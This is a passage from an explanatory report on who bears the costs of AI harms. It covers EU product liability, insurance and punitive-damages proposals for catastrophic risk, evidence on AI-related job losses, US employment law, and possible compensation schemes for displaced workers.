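The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product subject to strict liability. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data.

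Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The customer in the pharmacy example, who couldn't inspect the model, would benefit from both rules. Companies can't use their terms of service to avoid this liability. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue the importer or the developer's representative.

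The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and a maker can avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, so victims of a failed test would depend on each country's negligence law.

### Who would insure a catastrophe?

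Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for a disaster in advance, through its premiums. An insurer with $300 billion at stake would also want to inspect the company's tests, and could charge careless developers more. This incentive to take precautions disappears if insurers can't tell who is careful, because every developer would then pay the same premium.

AI developers may not be able to buy enough insurance. Anthropic has told investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The limited capital of reinsurers, the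 companies that insure insurers, supports this warning, although companies list every conceivable risk in such documents. The broker Aon put that capital at $715 billion worldwide at the end of 2024, and reinsurers also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers.

Insurance could still cover accidents that are large but not ruinous. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at about that level, so the public bears the risk of larger losses. A similar scheme of that size for AI would cover the damage from hacking many hospitals, but less than 2% of the harm in the earlier example.

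### Charging for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, the company needs much less money on hand, since it pays after a smaller accident, while it is still solvent. The proposal also fits the Hugging Face incident, in which an alarming failure did little damage. It leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own systems better than a legislator does.

Weil's proposal conflicts with current US law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, while Weil would allow them without either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. The $90 billion award in the example is 900 times the compensation, and an award of less than ten times the compensation would hardly change the company's decision. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that juries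 may not punish a defendant for harming people who aren't part of the case. A state legislature could authorise larger awards as a charge for risk instead of a punishment, but developers would challenge that law.

Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true figure were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award would be $9 billion instead of $90 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. A mistake in either direction would be expensive, but the present rule isn't neutral either, since it effectively sets the charge at zero.

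The company also has to be able to pay the award. A developer worth $20 billion could never pay $90 billion, so the scheme would favour small companies that take large risks. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance that also covers punitive damages. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

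## Who is responsible for jobs lost to AI

A copywriter whose employer replaces her with a chatbot may lose more money than most people injured by a faulty product, but she will almost never get compensation under injury law. Other laws give some protection to dismissed workers but very little to people who are never hired, and the best evidence suggests that AI has so far eliminated more jobs through reduced hiring than through dismissals.

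### Dismissals

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts and for 142,393 in the first 11 months of the year, or 21% of all cuts in that period (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

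These figures depend on how employers explain their own plans, and an executive who hired too many people has a reason to blame AI. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, which probably reflects a few large announcements more than a sudden change in what AI can do. Employers also announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

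Unemployment claims are a better measure because they don't depend on the employer's explanation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorted California's claims by how exposed each worker's occupation was to AI and found no statewide surge through May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology, though technology companies were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

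*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3%, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Dismissed workers often can't know the real reason they lost their jobs. About 9% of those surveyed credited AI with a promotion.

AI also creates jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new jobs building data centres. For the people involved, the new jobs don't make up for the layoffs, because few laid-off insurance clerks will become electricians, and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

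### Jobs that never open

The best-known study of hiring, Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

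The gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 15% a year earlier on the same measure. Older workers show no comparable gap. Young workers weren't leaving or losing these jobs any faster, so the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap between the fifth of occupations most exposed to it and the fifth least exposed. Exposed occupations had boomed early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT was released. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 after allowing for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Over 2022 to 2024, it was 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 in a large national survey, which is small enough to be due to chance.

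Later tests have found a similar pattern without settling the cause. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used government data to compare young with older workers, and exposed with other industries, and found a relative decline of about 16% in young workers' employment. A separate household survey showed a decline of about 12%, but only 2% under another method. The same calculation also gives declines of 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI, although exposed industries also employed fewer older workers in those recessions. Tucker found a 12.4% decline for ages 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, according to Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

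*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI itself reduces hiring. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, when GitHub launched its Copilot coding assistant for businesses in January 2023. Large firms find it easier to buy new software during a scheduled contract review, and these firms had set their review dates before Copilot existed. Some therefore adopted Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

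Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring was 29% lower after a year, or about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Departures didn't rise. The data end in June 2025 and cover only large firms, so Raymond and Dillon can't tell whether the people these firms didn't hire found work elsewhere. Dillon works for Microsoft's research division.

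National figures are harder to interpret. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the Copilot study, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one.

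### Changed tasks and lower pay

AI has so far changed most workers' jobs more than their pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers had instead reorganised work and added tasks such as checking AI output. The Stanford payroll records also show little difference in base pay between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, though they leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

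A study can find that AI has no effect on jobs even when it does. American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen calculate that even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, two standard comparisons based on US survey data couldn't have ruled out the loss. The studies that find little effect are good evidence against mass unemployment, but they can't show that nobody is losing work.

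### Why a displaced worker can't sue the developer

Selling something better or cheaper is lawful competition, even if the seller knows whose job it will replace. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), California's supreme court held that someone who interferes with a job that either side can end at will is liable only if they did something independently wrongful, such as fraud. A copywriter who lost such a job to AI would have to prove a wrongful act of that kind to win an interference claim against the developer.

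A negligence claim by the displaced worker would also fail, because she has lost income without any injury to her body or property. Lawyers call this purely economic loss, and courts rarely compensate it because one careless act can cost an almost unlimited number of people some income. In 2019 California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover earnings they had lost when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of the area.

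It would also be difficult to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. An insurer might buy an AI system and dismiss 100 claims handlers in a year when it also loses a big client. Perhaps 60 of them would have kept their jobs without the AI, but nobody could say which 60. The insurer could also have kept all 100 and used the AI to process claims faster. A graduate it never hired couldn't show that there would have been a job for them without the AI.

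Copyright owners have slightly better prospects. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement compensates authors and publishers because the company copied pirated books, not because its models compete with writers. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a federal judge suggested that flooding the market with competing AI-written works could count against a developer in a copyright case, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence. None of this would help the copywriter, because her employer normally owns what she wrote.

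### What employers owe

Employers have more duties than developers, but in the US those duties mostly concern giving notice of layoffs. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 applies to employers with at least 100 workers, not counting most part-time and very new staff. They must give 60 days' written notice before laying off, within a 30-day period, at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the staff at one site. If they lay off 500 or more people at the site, they must give notice whatever the share.

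An employer that replaces 300 of the 800 people at a site with AI must therefore normally give notice, because 300 is 37.5% of the staff. If the site has 1,000 people, 300 is only 30%, and the Act normally doesn't require notice. But notice would be due if the 300 were a whole operating unit, such as a call centre, because shutting a unit of 50 or more counts as a closing. Notice would also normally be due if the employer dismissed another 40 people within 90 days for the same reason, because the layoffs would be counted together and total 34%.

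The Act allows shorter notice after a natural disaster or a business shock that the employer couldn't reasonably foresee. A failing company seeking money to stay open can also delay notice of a closing, but not of a mass layoff. Replacing staff with AI will rarely qualify, because companies plan it months in advance. An employer that breaks the notice rule can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but no one can use the Act to stop the layoffs.

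Some states have stricter rules. California requires notice of 50 or more layoffs at a covered site, whatever share of the workforce they represent, and New York requires 90 days' notice of 250 or more, so the 300 workers at the larger site would get notice in either state. Since March 2025, New York's form has also included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether automation contributed to the layoffs. No employer ticked it in the first months, which suggests either that AI wasn't to blame or that employers are reluctant to report it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Illinois already requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring or dismissal, but that rule addresses discrimination rather than the replacement of workers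 by AI.

Unions have won stronger terms. After a long strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters got a contract that bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use AI. Las Vegas hotel workers negotiated six months' warning of new technology and $2,000 in severance for each year of service if it eliminates their job. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the US belong to a union, and junior programmers rarely do.

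A country can put more of the cost on the employer, as China has done. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators decided that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker it had replaced with AI. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so this was not an outside change that made the contract impossible to perform. A rule like this protects people who already have jobs, but it may make employers even more reluctant to hire new workers.

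### Do developers owe displaced workers anything?

The moral case against developers is that they foresee the loss, profit from it and could do something about it.

AI developers foresee some of the job losses. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and the AGI that OpenAI aims to build would outperform people at most paid work. But developers have been poor at predicting how many jobs will be lost and how soon. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has happened. Foresight also doesn't create a debt by itself, since a supermarket chain doesn't owe a corner shop compensation just because it knew its new store would ruin the shop.

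Developers differ from the supermarket in that they trained their models on text and code that working people wrote, so the copywriter helped to make the product that replaced her. But her contribution was tiny, and millions of people who still have jobs also contributed. This argument therefore supports a share for the public better than a payment to displaced workers in particular.

It is unclear whether developers profit. Anthropic was still making an operating loss in 2026, although each founder's shares were worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. A developer also receives only part of the wages its AI replaces. If an employer replaces a $60,000 clerk with $6,000 worth of AI, it saves $54,000, and competition may eventually force it to pass much of that on to consumers as lower prices. If responsibility is proportional to gain, the developer bears at most a tenth of it in this example.

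In the same example, the developer could replace only a tenth of the clerk's wages, even if it handed over the whole $6,000. But it has information that nobody else has. The Stanford study used Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude, and found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Publishing such data costs a developer little and gives governments and students some warning.

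Developers can reply, correctly, that employers decide whom to dismiss. This is a good reason for employers to pay severance, since they know the worker and keep the first savings. But it excuses a developer less if the developer advertises its product as a replacement for staff, or if an employer's rivals have all bought the product and the employer must buy it to compete. Developers can also point to consumers' gains, but a few dollars off everyone's insurance doesn't help a clerk who lost $60,000. When many people benefit and a few bear the losses, the case for compensating those few out of general taxation is strong.

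The best argument against leaving compensation to developers is that elected governments should decide how to share the cost. A company that chose which displaced workers to support, and on what terms, would be making social policy without a mandate. But a developer can't honestly make this argument while lobbying against the taxes that would pay for a public scheme. In the meantime, developers would still have a duty to publish what they know and to pay the taxes that legislators set.

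### Who would pay and who would decide

| Scheme | Who would pay | Who would decide | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer fund | The developer's shareholders, or a charity that owns shares | The developer or the charity | People whom the managers don't choose |
| Tax on AI use | Developers at first, then partly their customers | The legislature | Raises little until AI revenue is large |
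| Public shareholding | Existing shareholders if the state receives new shares, taxpayers if it buys them | The legislature and the fund's managers | Pays out too late for people losing jobs now |
| Wider unemployment insurance | Employers through payroll taxes, and perhaps general taxpayers | Legislatures and state agencies | People who have never held a job |

A developer could start a fund without waiting for a law, but it could also close the fund without asking anyone.

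In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of about 3% on AI companies' revenue. The tax would have raised about $1 billion from Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $7,000 for each of the 142,393 people whose job cuts employers blamed on AI. Taxing other developers would raise more, but the money would also have to be divided among more people, because the count misses many workers. The tax would also fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and a company that uses it to replace its clerks.

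A public shareholding would pay off mainly if AI companies came to earn a large share of national income. If the government held 5% of a $1 trillion company and paid out 4% of the stake's value each year, it would distribute $2 billion annually, or about $6 per American. Ordinary shares also wouldn't give the public much say over any of the five large US developers, because a founder or a guardian of the company's mission controls each board.

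A big advantage of unemployment insurance is that workers don't have to prove that AI caused their job loss. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme, helped workers only if officials found that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress let it lapse in 2022. But ordinary unemployment benefits are modest. California pays at most $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in total. Claimants also need a record of past work, which a graduate looking for a first job doesn't have. Denmark lets new graduates join an unemployment fund and claim benefits before they have ever worked.

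Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would instead use revenue from AI's productivity gains to hire people in caregiving, education and public services, Irwin and Brown report. This is the only one of these ideas aimed directly at people who can't find work. However, a programmer may not want to become a carer, and Congress would have to keep funding the jobs for years.

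### Promises and payments

Developers have promised training and research more readily than money for displaced workers. In September 2025 OpenAI pledged to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and to build a platform that matches workers with employers. In an April 2026 policy paper, it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, but it left it to governments to create the fund. The OpenAI Foundation has named jobs and economic impact as an area it will support. In 2025 the foundation gave away $41 million for all purposes, a tiny part of its wealth.

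Anthropic started its Economic Futures Program in June 2025 to fund research on AI and work, with grants of up to $50,000. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This could eventually provide far more money, but the pledge doesn't commit them to spend any of it on workers.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to use existing funds to retrain people who lose jobs to AI. This retraining does not compensate workers for lost wages, so they still depend on severance and ordinary unemployment benefits, neither of which comes from the AI developer.

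### Does a mission to benefit humanity cover these workers?

A clerk who loses her job to Claude is surely one of the people "materially affected" by Anthropic's conduct, so the company's directors must consider her interests, though they can give those interests almost any weight. It is less clear whether the phrase covers someone who would have been hired if not for Claude, because neither that person nor the directors can know that Claude was the reason.

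The most sensible reading of OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity is that the benefits must reach people broadly, including those whose work loses its value. On that reading, the Foundation's directors would breach their duty if they refused to consider displacement at all. Read literally, the mission might mean that no one may end up worse off, but a company bound by such a rule could hardly release anything useful. It might instead require only that total gains exceed total losses, but this would disregard the word "all", since a model could greatly increase national income while most workers became poorer.

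The nonprofit's directors would still have wide discretion over how to respond to job losses. They could reasonably decide that curing diseases does more for humanity than paying displaced clerks, and an attorney general would struggle to prove them wrong. OpenAI Group's mission-only rule probably doesn't cover jobs, because job loss isn't a safety or security issue in the usual sense. The Group's directors can therefore weigh profits against layoffs when deciding whether to sell, for example, an AI system that handles insurance claims.
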